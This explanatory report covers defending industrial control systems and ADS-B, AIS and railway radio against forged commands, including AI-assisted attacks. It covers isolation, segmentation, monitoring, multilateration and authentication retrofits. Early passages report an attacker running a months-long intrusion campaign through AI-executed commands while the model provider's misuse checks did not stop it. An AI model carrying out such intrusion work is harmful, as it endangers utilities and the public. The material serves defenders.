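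Criminals who are able to sabotage infrastructure may still have no reason to. The Monterrey intruder wanted government identities and data, and gave up on the control systems as soon as the passwords failed. A thief gains little by flooding a pumping station, although an extortionist might threaten to. States have clearer reasons for sabotage, but they already had specialists before AI. Suspected Iranian hackers, for example, had studied American controllers for years. AI probably makes the most difference to groups with a political motive but no industrial specialists, and there is little public evidence about how many of those exist.

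AI may matter more for how many targets one attacker can handle. Thomas, of Frenos, points out that it doesn't run out of patience or need sleep. Check Point Research attributes the whole Mexican campaign to a single operator, who worked through nine agencies in about two months. The 34 recorded sessions average 156 AI-executed commands each. In February 2026, Amazon's researchers said a small group using widely available AI tools had broken into more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries, according to Claims Journal.

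AI should speed up radio attacks much less than network attacks. In a hypothetical example, two attackers each need 20 hours to learn a channel and build a tool, then 4 hours per target. One works over a network, where AI cuts both times to a tenth. The other has to travel to each target with a transmitter, so AI cuts only the first 20 hours.

| | Without AI | Network attacker with AI | Radio attacker with AI |
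|---|---|---|---|
| One target | 24 hours | 2.4 hours | 6 hours |
| Ten targets | 60 hours | 6 hours | 42 hours |
| A hundred targets | 420 hours | 42 hours | 402 hours |

The network attacker saves 90 per cent however many targets there are. The radio attacker saves 75 per cent on the first target but only about 4 per cent across a hundred. AI might therefore lead more people to make first attempts on radio channels without making a large coordinated attack much easier.

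Attackers do not always need AI to target many sites. In July 2026, attackers targeted over 100 American water systems with no reported use of AI, perhaps because many of the systems were so alike. AI would help attackers most where every site is different and they would otherwise have to work out each one separately.

### Defenders' use of the same tools

Industrial security has too few specialists, so a tool that supplies some of their knowledge is at least as useful to defenders as to attackers. In June 2026, Dragos launched an AI assistant, EmberAI. According to SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026), analysts can ask it in ordinary language about their equipment, its weaknesses and the activity on their network, and it ranks threats by their likely effect on operations. People still make the final decisions. This description comes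 from Dragos, and SC Media reports no measured results.

The August advisory tells owners to look for signs of intrusion such as connections from unexpected computers or countries, activity outside working hours, and controller changes that don't match a work order. A model is well suited to this because it could compare a night's records with the maintenance schedule far more consistently than a tired operator. But the plant has to keep those records, and many small utilities lack both the equipment and the staff to do so.

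Dragos concludes from Monterrey that prevention alone will become less effective and that owners need to detect intruders inside their networks. Dragos sells products that do this, and prevention worked in this case. Its argument still has some merit, because a gateway protected only by a password is unlikely to hold as well against the models of late 2026.

AI companies can also help defend against attacks, since they receive evidence of misuse when attackers use their models. Anthropic said that it uses examples of malicious activity to improve Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6 included checks that could disrupt misuse. These measures protect even utilities that have done nothing to secure their own systems. However, they did not prevent the Mexican campaign, which ran for weeks before the accounts were banned, and they do not cover open-weight models.

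AI speeds up some of the owner's work much more than the rest, as it does for the radio attacker. Suppose a utility has 16 remote sites, and needs five working days to find out which are exposed and one day at each site to fix the connection. If AI finds the exposed sites in an hour, the total falls from 21 days to a little over 16. The owner still needs people, replacement parts and permission to interrupt the service, while an attacker can switch to a better model on the day it comes out. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told Sabin that attackers will stay faster as long as defence depends on budget cycles and years of legislation.

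Some of the new support is aimed at those slower costs. Sabin's October report mentions schemes from the White House, AI companies and security organisations to give resources to critical infrastructure operators. One is a foundation that Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, set up for American utilities.

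## Protecting a channel without changing it

An owner who cannot replace an old controller can still limit who can send it messages. Forescout calls network isolation the main practical defence where a protocol has weak authentication or none. Isolation does not improve the controller's own authentication, so anyone who gets into the isolated network can still operate it.

### Taking devices off the internet

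After the July 2026 attacks on American water systems, CISA told utilities to disconnect their controllers from the internet. Staff who need to work remotely should first log in to a gateway or a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into the utility's own network. CISA also advised accepting connections only from known computers and keeping a clean copy of each controller's program.

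The best-documented campaign of this kind began in October 2024, when the scanning company Censys found nearly 400 control screens for US water facilities on the internet, all using the same browser-based software. *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* (2025) reports that 95 required a login, 264 let anyone view the plant's readings, and 40 let anyone operate the equipment. The view-only screens were also a risk. EPA and CISA (2024) warn that an exposed screen can reveal maps of the distribution system, event logs and security settings, and in PLCBench, AI agents were noticeably more successful when they had extra information about the process.

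Censys doubted that utilities would respond well to a security company, so it contacted the software's manufacturer and the EPA instead. It sent the EPA its list on 8 October, and the agency gave priority to the 304 screens without a login. Nine days later, 24 per cent of the systems had protection, and by mid-November 58 per cent did. In May 2025 fewer than 20 screens remained open, under 6 per cent of the original number.

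The May figure comes from Censys's own scans, so it does not depend on what utilities told the EPA. A device whose internet address has changed can look disconnected, so Censys identified the screens by the owner and place they displayed. There was no comparison group, but the number of exposed Rockwell controllers took six years to fall by 47 per cent, so it is hard to believe that this drop would have happened anyway.

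The campaign had some unusual advantages, because the screens showed who owned them and a single manufacturer could help all the owners. The manufacturer's first reply to Censys was "polite but tepid", but after the EPA contacted it, it helped its customers add a second login step.

The number of exposed fuel gauges fell almost as quickly without such a list. These devices measure the fuel in tanks at petrol stations, hospitals and airports, and detect leaks. The United States averaged 4,815 internet addresses with an exposed gauge each month in 2025. That number fell by 56 per cent between March and June 2026, to 2,354, according to *Thousands of Exposed Fuel Gauges Just Left the Internet* (Umbelino, 2026). Suspected Iranian attackers had been breaking into the gauges, and a fuel industry association issued an urgent warning on 14 April.

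Umbelino, of the security company Bitsight, checked that the fall was real by comparing gauges that used two different network settings. Between January and June, the number using the common setting fell by 65 per cent, and the number using the rarer one by only 4 per cent. Changing addresses or patchy scans would have affected both groups. Umbelino estimates that about three-quarters of the addresses that disappeared from the common setting were genuine removals.

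Umbelino thinks owners were acting on the warnings. An internet provider could have produced much the same pattern by starting to block the common setting. But a separate scan of the gauges' web pages found similar falls across settings (40 and 38 per cent), which fits Umbelino's explanation better.

CISA's own figures are less informative about exposure. The agency offers organisations a free service that scans their internet-facing systems for flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Remediation Times Drop Sharply as Cyber Hygiene Take Up Surges* reports that many more organisations have joined and that repairs have become much faster. But faster repairs don't show that controllers have been disconnected, and organisations that volunteer for scans probably take more care than most. The magazine also reports CISA's finding that 63 per cent of OT protocols in the government services sector were exposed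 to the internet.

Paganini reports that on 21 August 2026 CISA published guidance on how utilities can find their own exposed equipment. The agency appears not to have published how many controllers owners have disconnected since July. Umbelino argues that CISA and similar bodies should measure such results systematically, which seems right, since otherwise nobody can tell which warnings work.

The number of industrial hosts exposed to the internet has barely changed worldwide. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counted about 134,000 in early 2026, roughly 4 per cent more than in 2024. Bitsight's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (2026), which counts differently, found the total flat for most of 2025. Cybersecurity Dive's *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (2026) likewise reports that neither hacking campaigns nor published flaws had reduced exposure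 much. Europe's share fell from 36.5 to 32 per cent, which implies a drop from about 47,000 hosts to 43,000. Censys suggests that European security rules may have contributed, but says its data cannot prove it.

### Why exposure returns

A utility can disconnect every controller it knows about and still have others online. Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, reports that contractors may have connected most of the exposed water controllers without the utilities realising. A contractor who repairs a remote pump, for example, may fit a cellular modem to monitor the pump and never remove the modem.

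Utilities' records of their own equipment are often poor. In the cities that the July attackers targeted, Forescout found remote-access services that carried water utilities' names but had been abandoned for months or years. One server had shown only its software's default start page since April 2019.

Most water utilities also have little money or expertise for security, as Cybersecurity Dive notes. The problem extends beyond small towns. In November 2024 the EPA's inspector general found critical or high-risk flaws at 96 utilities that supply about 26 million people in total, or roughly 270,000 each on average.

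Outsiders who find an exposed controller often can't tell whom to warn. Censys (2026) found that about 70 per cent of exposed industrial hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, a share that had been stable for two and a half years. The public registration for an address on these networks usually names the phone company, which has no authority over the controller. Forescout found 15 exposed devices in one Minnesota city that appeared to have a single owner. They plausibly belonged to the city's water utility, but nothing in the data confirmed it.

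Warnings work better when someone can match the address to an owner. In June 2025 the EPA told Colorado's water regulator about four exposed control systems, and the regulator immediately contacted all four utilities, according to Aqua Talk's *Coordination with Public Water Systems on SCADA Vulnerabilities* (2025). When the owner can't be identified, a phone company could forward the warning to whoever pays for the modem, although that may be a contractor.

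Some devices also reappear online. In Umbelino's scan of fuel gauges with known flaws in their web pages, the number in the United States fell from about 448 a month to 235 in May, then rose to 320 in June. Only 12 of the 320 were new, and most of the others had been out of view for only a month or two. Some may have had unreliable connections, and owners may have reconnected others because they missed the convenience.

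### Separating the networks inside

Disconnecting a controller from the internet does not protect it from an intruder who is already in its owner's network. Owners can limit how far an intruder can move by dividing the network into zones separated by firewalls, a practice known as segmentation. Each firewall allows only the connections on an approved list.

On an undivided network, a control room and 16 pumping stations make 136 pairs of sites that can contact each other. Only 16 of these pairs need to communicate, because each station deals only with the control room. If firewalls block the other 120, an intruder who breaks into one station cannot send commands directly to the rest. But an intruder who takes over the control room's computer can still send commands to all 16 stations, because the firewalls allow commands from that computer.

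In April, CISA (2026) and other US agencies published a guide to adapting this approach to OT, but there are few public measurements of how much it reduces successful attacks. The best evidence may be GPT-5.5's test results, which suggest that a separate network protected a plant much better than the controller did. Newer models have weakened that protection, so a barrier tested in 2025 may no longer be good enough.

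#### One-way links

A plant that only needs to send data out can use a one-way link, or data diode. In a typical design, a single optical fibre connects a light source on the plant's side to a light sensor on the office's side. The office receives readings but has no physical means of sending anything back, even if an attacker steals a password or exploits a software flaw there.

Nobody can control the plant through a one-way link. The office can't confirm that data arrived or ask for a missing reading, so the plant may have to send everything more than once. Updates have to come in by some other route, often a contractor's laptop or a memory stick, which can carry malware past the diode. A one-way link therefore suits a power station with staff on site much better than an unstaffed pumping station whose operators need to start the pumps from 20 km away.

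#### Gateways between sites

If a site needs commands from elsewhere, its owner can put a gateway at each end of the connection. In the valve example, the control room sends its usual message, 7, 2, 40. The gateway there adds a message authentication code and sends the result across the network. The gateway at the valve checks the code, removes it, and passes on the original message. Neither the control room's software nor the valve's controller has to change.

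A forger on the network between the gateways cannot produce a valid code, but messages on the cable between the second gateway and the valve are still in the old format, so a forger who plugs in there doesn't need one. Help Net Security, reporting CISA's guidance, likewise says this "wrapping" gives no protection beyond the gateway's coverage. The gateway will also add a valid code to a false command if an intruder controls the computer that sends it.

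Wrapping can still be attractive when upgrades are expensive. Some operators told CISA that upgrading one component to support secure communication cost as much as the component itself. The operators often compared the cost of secure protocols with the cost of segmentation and monitoring, which they found more predictable and easier to justify.

Forescout recommends a different kind of gateway for people who work remotely. The gateway connects to the controller and sends the user only a picture of the screen, so the user's laptop never exchanges messages with the controller. Malware on the laptop therefore can't send it commands directly. But someone who steals the user's login can still click the same buttons, so the gateway needs strong authentication of its own.

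### Key switches and monitoring

Many controllers have a physical key switch. When the switch is set to "run", the controller typically refuses new programs from the network, and an engineer has to turn the key on site before loading one. This would stop an intruder from replacing the program, which attackers did at American sites in the spring of 2026. The switch works only if staff turn it back to "run" afterward. In 2017 attackers put malicious code into safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, where the switches had been left in the programming position.

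On many models the switch does not block ordinary writes, because operators need to change settings while the plant is running. An intruder could still raise the tank's stopping level from 4 metres to 9. The switch also requires an engineer to drive to the site for every program change, which a utility with dozens of remote stations may find hard to accept.

Monitoring can catch some of what the other measures let through. Traffic on a control network is very repetitive, so the warning signs in the August advisory, such as a connection from an unexpected computer, stand out much more than they would on an office network. Forescout also advises keeping approved copies of controllers' programs offline. Comparing the running programs with these copies can reveal tampering even if the intruder has falsified the operators' screens.

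A monitor usually raises the alarm only after the controller has received the command. For the tank, which takes four hours to overflow, an alert within five minutes leaves staff plenty of time to respond. For a circuit breaker that opens at once, the same alert only helps them understand why the power is off. A system that blocks suspicious commands would act sooner, but it could mistakenly block a genuine command in an emergency, so operators often prefer an alarm.

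An intruder is also hard to detect by monitoring when they use a permitted computer, at a normal hour, to send a command that operators often send. Somebody has to notice that the command makes no sense at that moment, which requires knowledge of the plant as well as the network. And an alarm is of little use to a utility with no one on duty to read it.

### Checking a reported position

Receivers can detect a false position report in a different way, by comparing it with physical evidence. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second). If several ground stations record exactly when they receive the same ADS-B message, the differences between those times depend on where the transmitter really is. Multilateration uses these differences to estimate the transmitter's position, which can then be compared with the reported one.

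Suppose three stations lie on a west-east line, with 40 km between neighbors. A message gives an aircraft's position as 30 km north of the middle station. Ignoring altitude, that position is 50 km from each outer station, so a signal sent from there should travel 20 km farther to reach them and arrive about 67 microseconds later than at the middle station.

| Station | Expected delay after the middle station | Measured delay |
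|---|---|---|
| West | 67 microseconds | 133 microseconds |
| East | 67 microseconds | 40 microseconds |

The measured delays don't match the claimed position, so the aircraft is not where the message says. The delay at the western station corresponds to 40 km, the full distance between it and the middle station, so the signal must have come from due east of the middle station and passed over it on the way west. The delay at the eastern station corresponds to 12 km. A transmitter 14 km east of the middle station fits both delays, since it would be 26 km from the eastern station, 12 km farther than from the middle one. The police can start their search there.

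The check does not depend on why the position is wrong, so it can expose forged broadcasts, as a signature can, and also the effects of false satellite signals, which a signature cannot expose.

#### Accuracy and coverage

A timing error of a tenth of a microsecond changes the calculated difference in distance by 30 metres. The position error can be much larger if all the stations lie in roughly the same direction from the aircraft. Two stations may be enough to show that a claim is false, but finding an aircraft's position and altitude from timing alone generally takes four.

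Coverage is the main limit because the stations need a clear line of sight to the aircraft. Over flat ground, a station can receive an airliner at 10,000 metres from about 410 km away, but an aircraft at 300 metres from only about 70 km. Tracking low-flying aircraft therefore requires a much denser network, and there is nowhere to put the stations in the middle of an ocean.

Multilateration can also fail under attack. Stations often set their clocks by navigation satellites, so jamming the satellite signals may disrupt the check just when controllers need it. A forger with several coordinated transmitters, each close to one station, could imitate the expected delays, though this is far harder than sending a false message from one cheap radio.

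Other checks need only one station. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* tested a program that examines small irregularities in the radio signal. It detected 99.34 per cent of messages forged from the ground and wrongly flagged 0.43 per cent of genuine ones. An aircraft sends about 7,200 position reports an hour, so a controller alerted to every flagged message would get about 31 false alarms an hour for each aircraft. A usable system would have to wait for several suspicious messages before raising an alarm.

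Programs can also test whether a series of reports is plausible. If a ship's reported position jumps 5 km in a minute, which implies a speed of about 160 knots, the report is certainly wrong. A patient forger can avoid such jumps. Shifting an aircraft's reported position by a further metre with each message changes its apparent speed by less than 1 per cent, but puts the reported position more than 7 km off after an hour.

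*New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* describes models trained to detect slow changes like this. The best one scored 98.9 per cent on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. It took 7.26 seconds to reach a decision, during which an airliner flies about 1.8 km. An air traffic controller could tolerate that delay, since radar screens take about as long to refresh, but it would be too long for a pilot responding to a collision alert.

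#### Ships beyond the horizon

Near the coast, the authorities can compare a ship's AIS report with radar. Farther out they need satellite images, which may be hours old. A ship at 15 knots covers about 83 km in three hours, so a three-hour-old image can only rule out reported positions more than 83 km from where it shows the ship. Radar satellites work through clouds that block ordinary cameras, but an image of a ship of the right length in the right place still doesn't prove which ship it is.

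Sanctions officials may have weeks to build a case, so old images are often good enough for them. A ship's past is also useful evidence, as it was with the *Khat Shekan*, a supposed tanker with no earlier voyages.

### Why little of this helps a train

A train that responds to any radio in range has no internet connection for its owner to remove. A firewall or a gateway in the dispatcher's office can't protect it either, because someone in a nearby field can transmit to the train directly. Switching off the train's receiver would block these transmissions, but would also remove the protection that radio-stop provides.

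Cross-checking is possible in principle, since several stations could locate the sender of a false radio-stop signal by comparing when it reached each station. But the train must brake at once. At 120 km/h, it would travel about 230 metres in the seven seconds the ADS-B program takes, and could reach an obstacle before it began to slow down. Locating the sender would be more useful afterwards, when it could help police, who needed months to catch the man in Wrocław, and help dispatchers decide when trains may move again.

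Taiwan's high-speed railway could add a system that detects radios in unexpected places because its radios register with the network. Radio-stop has no such registration, and the same is largely true of the North American end-of-train device and the receivers for German grid commands. For grid commands, owners can at least limit the damage by putting less equipment under the receiver's control, as EFR advised for very large power plants, but a railway can't do the same with a train's emergency brakes.

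## Adding authentication to existing protocols

Adding authentication to an existing protocol lets a receiver distinguish genuine messages from forged ones while most of the equipment stays in place. Firewalls limit who can reach the receiver, and cross-checks help expose false messages afterwards, but neither enables the receiver to make that distinction itself.

### What a retrofit must supply

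In the valve example, the control room sends 7, 2, 40 to open valve 7 to 40 per cent. To authenticate that message, both ends need a key. If all the valves share one key, a thief who extracts it from a single roadside cabinet can command every valve. Giving each valve its own key prevents this, but a control room with 200 valves must then manage 200 keys.

Each message also needs a counter, covered by the authentication tag, to prevent replay. The valve's controller has to keep the last accepted counter value through a power cut, because a controller that restarts from zero with the same key will accept recordings of old commands.

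The owner also has to decide what the receiver does when a check fails. Dropping the message blocks forged commands, but also genuine ones from a sender whose key has expired. An owner who renews the keys of 200 devices every two years does 100 renewals a year. If one in a hundred goes wrong, one device a year stops accepting commands from its control room. That may be tolerable for a valve that staff can turn by hand, but much less so for an emergency stop.

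CISA recommends introducing authentication gradually, according to GovWin's *Contractor Implications of CISA's OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026). Owners first sign messages without dropping any that fail the check, then enforce the check more strictly as they gain confidence. During the first phase, failed checks can alert staff to forged commands and to devices with the wrong keys, but the forged commands still work, so an owner who never moves to the second phase remains unprotected against them.

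### The secure versions of industrial protocols

DNP3 Secure Authentication leaves messages readable and authenticates the important ones, such as commands. When a substation receives an order to open a breaker, it replies with a challenge containing a fresh random number. The control room uses a secret key to compute a tag over the challenge and the order, and the substation opens the breaker only if the tag is correct. An attacker who records the exchange cannot reuse it later because the next challenge will contain a different number. To avoid the extra round trip, the control room can also send the order with a tag already attached.

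Several other protocols use TLS, which also protects web connections. The two devices exchange certificates, in which an authority they both trust confirms each device's public key. They agree on new secret keys for the session, and TLS then encrypts, tags and numbers what they send. With Modbus, the message inside stays the same, so engineers can keep much of their existing software.

| Secure version | Date | What it protects |
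|---|---|---|
| IEC 62351 | from 2007 | Several electricity protocols, including IEC 60870-5-104, with tags or TLS |
| DNP3 Secure Authentication | 2012 (fifth version) | Origin and integrity of important DNP3 messages, without encryption |
| CIP Security | 2015 | EtherNet/IP, which Rockwell controllers use, with TLS |
| Modbus/TCP Security | 2018 | Modbus connections, with TLS |
| OPC UA | 2006 to 2008 | Its own connections, with signing alone or signing and encryption |

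OPC UA, which lets devices from different manufacturers exchange data, is the exception in this table because its designers included security from the beginning. Users can choose no protection, signing, or signing with encryption.

An intruder who connects to a controller from the internet, as in the American water attacks, would need a stolen key to get past any of these measures. Like a gateway, these measures would not stop an intruder who has taken over the control room's computer.

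### How many owners use them

Few of the devices that researchers found on the internet used these versions. *Missed Opportunities* (Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2022) reports scans of the whole IPv4 address space between April and July 2021 for ten protocols that can use TLS. The scans found about 967,000 systems, of which 6.5 per cent offered TLS. The share was 7.2 per cent among systems using newer protocols designed with TLS in mind, and 0.4 per cent among those using older protocols to which TLS was added later.

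| Protocol | Systems using the original version | Systems offering TLS |
|---|---|---|
| Modbus | 30,083 | 0 |
| IEC 60870-5-104 | 4,484 | 1 |
| EtherNet/IP | 1,613 | 111 |
| DNP3 | 503 | 5 |

These figures are weak evidence about networks that outsiders cannot reach. An owner careful enough to install secure Modbus would probably also keep the controller off the internet, so adoption inside plants may have been higher. The scans also tested for TLS, so they would have missed DNP3 devices that used Secure Authentication without it. But the exposed devices needed protection most, and after three years none of the 30,083 Modbus systems had a visible secure counterpart.

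Even owners who choose a secure protocol can leave its security off. Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues (2020), in *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA*, scanned the internet every week for seven months. In the last scan they found 1,114 OPC UA servers that offered data or control, and 92 per cent had a configuration weakness.

Of those servers, 270 offered no communication security, and another 280 offered only methods that the standard had deprecated. The remaining 564 supported a method that was still sound, but only 16 of them rejected weaker ones, and 409 presented certificates weaker than the method they advertised. Several hundred devices shared one certificate, so someone who extracted the private key from one device could impersonate the others.

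Some of these weaknesses matter less than others. An attacker still needs skill and computing power to exploit an outdated algorithm, but needs neither to attack a server with no security. The combined figure of 92 per cent does not distinguish between these cases. For this kind of protocol, the 24 per cent with security switched off are more worrying, because their owners had bought equipment that could authenticate messages and were not using it.

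More recent accounts suggest that both problems persist, though they don't give comparable counts. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* reports that adoption of secure Modbus is still limited, and describes this as understandable given how long the equipment lasts. *An Experimental Study of Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection for OPC UA* (2026) notes that real installations may mix secure and insecure settings, or leave encryption off, for speed or compatibility.

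### Why operators hold back

CISA investigated what keeps operators from securing OT communication in *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate*, published on 10 February 2026. It interviewed owners and operators in water and wastewater, transport, chemicals, energy, and food and agriculture. According to WaterISAC, equipment makers and standards bodies also helped develop the guidance. Such interviews can explain why people avoid a technology, but not how common each reason is.

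According to Help Net Security, operators had to pay not only for the new component but also for staff training, certificate management and sometimes a licence to switch the security on. Depending on one supplier was also a risk. According to GovWin, one owner had to remove an entire system after the company behind its proprietary design went out of business.

Many operators also feared that security measures would cause outages. Older processors might take too long to compute an authentication tag for a message with a deadline of a few milliseconds. Encryption would make faults harder to diagnose. If a certificate expired unnoticed, a device might discard a critical safety message.

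Certificates are a particular problem because security teams look after them while operators look after the field devices, so neither group may be fully responsible for renewing the certificates. Most of the operators in the study found the work difficult and needed outside help.

Some operators considered ignoring certificate expiry dates at first. An expired certificate still shows that the sender holds the right private key, so ignoring the date does not help a forger who lacks that key. However, a stolen key remains useful for longer, so the owner needs another way to cancel it.

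CISA advises owners to add authentication first where a forged message could do the most harm, such as in remote access, connections between networks, and changes to a device's program or firmware. That order fits the attacks of spring 2026, in which intruders replaced controllers' programs. Signing program changes also avoids most of the timing problem, because an engineer loading a new program can wait an extra second.

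The agency wants manufacturers to turn security on by default, publish measurements of how much delay and bandwidth use it adds, and make upgrades simpler. CISA and other US agencies had already issued *Secure by Demand* (2025), which lists what buyers of OT equipment should ask of suppliers. According to GovWin, the requests include security features at no extra charge and algorithms that owners can update without replacing the hardware. Updatable algorithms matter because controllers bought today may still be running when owners have to adopt quantum-resistant cryptography.

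### Signing before encrypting

CISA prioritizes signing over encryption because signing addresses the more dangerous attack. Signing also leaves traffic readable, so engineers can still diagnose faults and monitoring systems can still look for suspicious commands. Operators had worried about losing these abilities because many assumed that secure communication always means encrypting all traffic.

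Secrecy matters for some messages. CISA recommends encrypting passwords and key exchanges, since anyone who reads them can then forge commands. Detailed process data may also be worth encrypting, because it made AI agents more successful in PLCBench. An owner who can't add signing and encryption at the same time should add signing first, because reading process data does not by itself give an intruder control of anything.

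### Whether separation is the better use of money

A small utility may get more protection per dollar from separating its networks than from adding authentication. Suppose it has 16 stations with 12 devices each, and an upgrade costs $1,000 per device. Authenticating everything would cost $192,000. A $2,000 firewall at each station would cost $32,000, a sixth as much, and the utility would not have to change the software that runs its pumps.

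Richard Groome of the security company e2e-assure argues in Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) that some sites have little choice but to run without authentication, because the hardware may be too weak, the manufacturer may not support the change, or the change may fall outside the plant's safety certification. He recommends closer monitoring and other controls around such equipment. His company sells monitoring, but the constraints he lists are real and match what operators told CISA.

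According to GovWin's summary, CISA objects that attackers keep getting through. Hackers working for the Chinese state have repeatedly reached field networks that their owners believed were separate. AI agents' recent progress in attacking corporate networks strengthens that objection.

A utility whose controllers are still on the internet should clearly pay for network separation first, because it removes the easiest attack quickly and cheaply. After that, the case for authentication is stronger. A second firewall may fail in the same way as the first, while requiring signed program changes would stop an intruder who got past both firewalls but had no key. Owners who are replacing equipment anyway should buy devices that can authenticate messages, since they will pay for installation either way.

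### Why broadcasts are harder

A controller and its control room can exchange certificates before they start operating. An aircraft's ADS-B transmitter makes no such exchange with its receivers. It broadcasts its position to everyone in range, including aircraft it has had no previous contact with and receivers that cannot reply.

Each message in the main international version of ADS-B has only 56 bits for data. A 128-bit authentication tag is more than twice that size, and even a 32-bit tag would leave only 24 bits for the position. Sending a 128-bit tag separately would take three more messages for every report, quadrupling ADS-B traffic on a channel that radar and collision-avoidance systems also use.

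A shared secret key would be unsafe even if the tag fitted, because anyone who extracted it from one receiver could impersonate any aircraft. A digital signature avoids that risk but takes up more space, and a 512-bit signature would fill ten messages. If each message has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, the report and all ten parts of its signature would arrive together only about 31 per cent of the time.

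Researchers have proposed encrypting the report itself, which would take no extra space with the right method. But older receivers could not read encrypted reports, so aircraft with new transmitters would disappear from the displays of everyone who had not upgraded. *CABBA* (Ngamboé, Niu and colleagues, 2023) rejects encryption for this reason and notes that no earlier proposal met both the security requirements and the limits on bandwidth and compatibility.

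### Releasing the key later

One solution, called TESLA, is to authenticate each message with a tag made from a secret key and publish the key shortly afterwards. TESLA was already an internet standard by 2013, when *On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol* discussed it for ADS-B. Its tags are as short as those made with a shared key, but it offers much of the protection of a signature because receivers get the key only when it is too late to misuse it.

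Suppose an aircraft changes its key every five seconds. Before the flight, it picks a random final key and puts it through a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. The result is the second-to-last key. The aircraft repeats the calculation to produce a chain of earlier keys, back to a starting value that it signs and publishes. During the flight, it uses the keys in the opposite order from the one in which it computed them.

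From 12:00:00 to 12:00:05 the aircraft tags its messages with key 1, which nobody else knows. Receivers store the messages. At 12:00:05 the aircraft switches to key 2 and releases key 1. A receiver puts key 1 through the one-way function, sees that the result matches the signed starting value, and uses key 1 to check the stored tags. Someone who now knows key 1 cannot work out key 2, because that would mean reversing the function.

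If the release of key 1 gets lost, the receiver can recover key 1 by applying the function once to key 2 when it arrives. The loss causes a delay but does not break the chain.

The scheme's security depends on the receiver's clock. Anyone can compute a valid tag with key 1 after 12:00:05, so the receiver must reject any message tagged with that key that arrives later. A receiver whose clock is ten seconds slow would accept forgeries. SAT, an early design for ADS-B, took the time from satellite navigation, so interference with satellite navigation could also undermine the authentication.

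### The cost for ADS-B

SAT used 16-bit tags to save space, but Ngamboé and colleagues calculate that it would still have increased an aircraft's transmissions by about 35 per cent. A 16-bit tag also has only 65,536 possible values, few enough for an attacker to try them all.

CABBA puts the tag in an additional layer of the same radio signal, which older receivers ignore. This leaves room for much longer tags and adds no transmission time to ordinary reports. Only the keys, signatures and certificates need extra transmissions. Using a day of traffic recorded near Paris, CABBA's designers estimated that these would add at most 5.76 per cent to the number of messages in the most demanding setting, and 2.38 per cent in the least demanding.

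The receiver also has to wait for the key. With a new key every five seconds, the average wait is 2.5 seconds if nothing gets lost. Allowing for losses, the researchers expect about 3 seconds near an airport tower, 4 seconds in the wider approach area and up to 14 seconds for aircraft far from the station in a large en-route sector. They compare this with the 10 seconds a typical radar takes to refresh.

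The last of these estimates is too low. Its formula allows for no more than two lost keys in a row, which works well when losses are rare, but the researchers assumed that 83 per cent of messages are lost at that distance. If each loss is independent, the average wait would be about 27 seconds. The assumed loss rate may be too high, because the measurements behind it counted a message as lost if any receiver in range missed it. Controllers could also display the report at once and mark it as unconfirmed until the key arrived.

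For collision avoidance, the researchers consider a 3-second delay acceptable because resolution advisories come 15 to 35 seconds before a possible collision. With 15 seconds of warning, the delay would take up a fifth of the crew's time. CABBA also authenticates only the ADS-B broadcasts, not the replies that TCAS uses to measure distance. If forged replies caused the false alerts near Washington in 2025, CABBA would not have prevented them.

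The chain is useful even to a receiver that has not yet obtained an aircraft's certificate. If a forger starts sending reports under the aircraft's identity, the forger's keys will belong to a different chain, so the receiver can separate the two senders, although it does not yet know which is the real aircraft.

The public tests so far have covered compatibility with old equipment, but not the complete system in flight. The team sent CABBA messages to two commercial receivers on the ground, one for light aircraft and one for business jets and airliners, and both displayed the ordinary position data correctly. Several of the researchers worked for the aircraft and avionics companies Bombardier and Collins Aerospace, which gave them relevant experience but also a commercial interest in a solution that works with existing products.

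Ngamboé and colleagues expect that agreeing on a standard and making it mandatory will take at least 5 to 10 years. Some avionics might need only new software, but countries would have to agree on who issues the certificates. The researchers suggest extending the international directory that border authorities use to check electronic passports, which had 90 participating countries. The 2020 equipment standard already describes the extra signal layer as an option, but using it for authentication would be a further step. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) still lists scale and compatibility with older equipment as obstacles to cryptographic protection for ADS-B.

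### Signed messages for ships

The VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) gives ships new, less crowded data channels alongside AIS, so a station can send an ordinary AIS message and put the signature on a separate channel. Ships with new equipment can check the signature, while those with older equipment still receive the message.

The lighthouse authorities of the UK and Ireland tested authenticated AIS messages at sea in September 2024. *Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* (2026) describes how they broadcast a virtual buoy, a navigation mark that exists only on ships' screens, from a laboratory near the busy port of Felixstowe. They chose this kind of message because a crew cannot check it by sight or radar.

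The mark meant that ships should pass to its north. Immediately after the message, the station sent a 512-bit signature covering both the message and its time of transmission, to prevent replay. The existing equipment on the test ship *Alert* displayed the mark correctly, and a separate test receiver on board verified the signature.

The researchers then sent an unsigned message that changed the mark to one that ships should pass on the south side. The ship's own screen replaced the genuine mark with the false one, but the test receiver's chart rejected the forgery and kept the original. The trial showed that signing works alongside old equipment but does not protect a ship that has not upgraded.

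An earlier version of the system sent the signatures over AIS itself, which added so much traffic that only a small share of messages could be protected. The researchers calculated that the new channels can carry a signature for every AIS message. That may change with the move to quantum-resistant cryptography. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, one of the new US standards, is 2,420 bytes, about 38 times the size of the one in the trial.

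A lighthouse authority could easily be among the first to sign its messages, because it operates a limited number of stations and can protect their keys itself. Signing the position reports of more than 300,000 ships would require flag states, shipowners and equipment makers to issue and replace keys worldwide. Until nearly all ships signed their reports, a receiver that rejected unsigned ones would hide real ships from its crew.

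The rules are moving slowly in this direction. IALA, the international organisation for aids to navigation, recommended in December 2022 that its members work towards authentication for all their data. IALA's *Authenticating AIS and VDES* (2026) describes a guideline based on the British and Irish work. The trial's researchers had expected the guideline to appear in June 2025.

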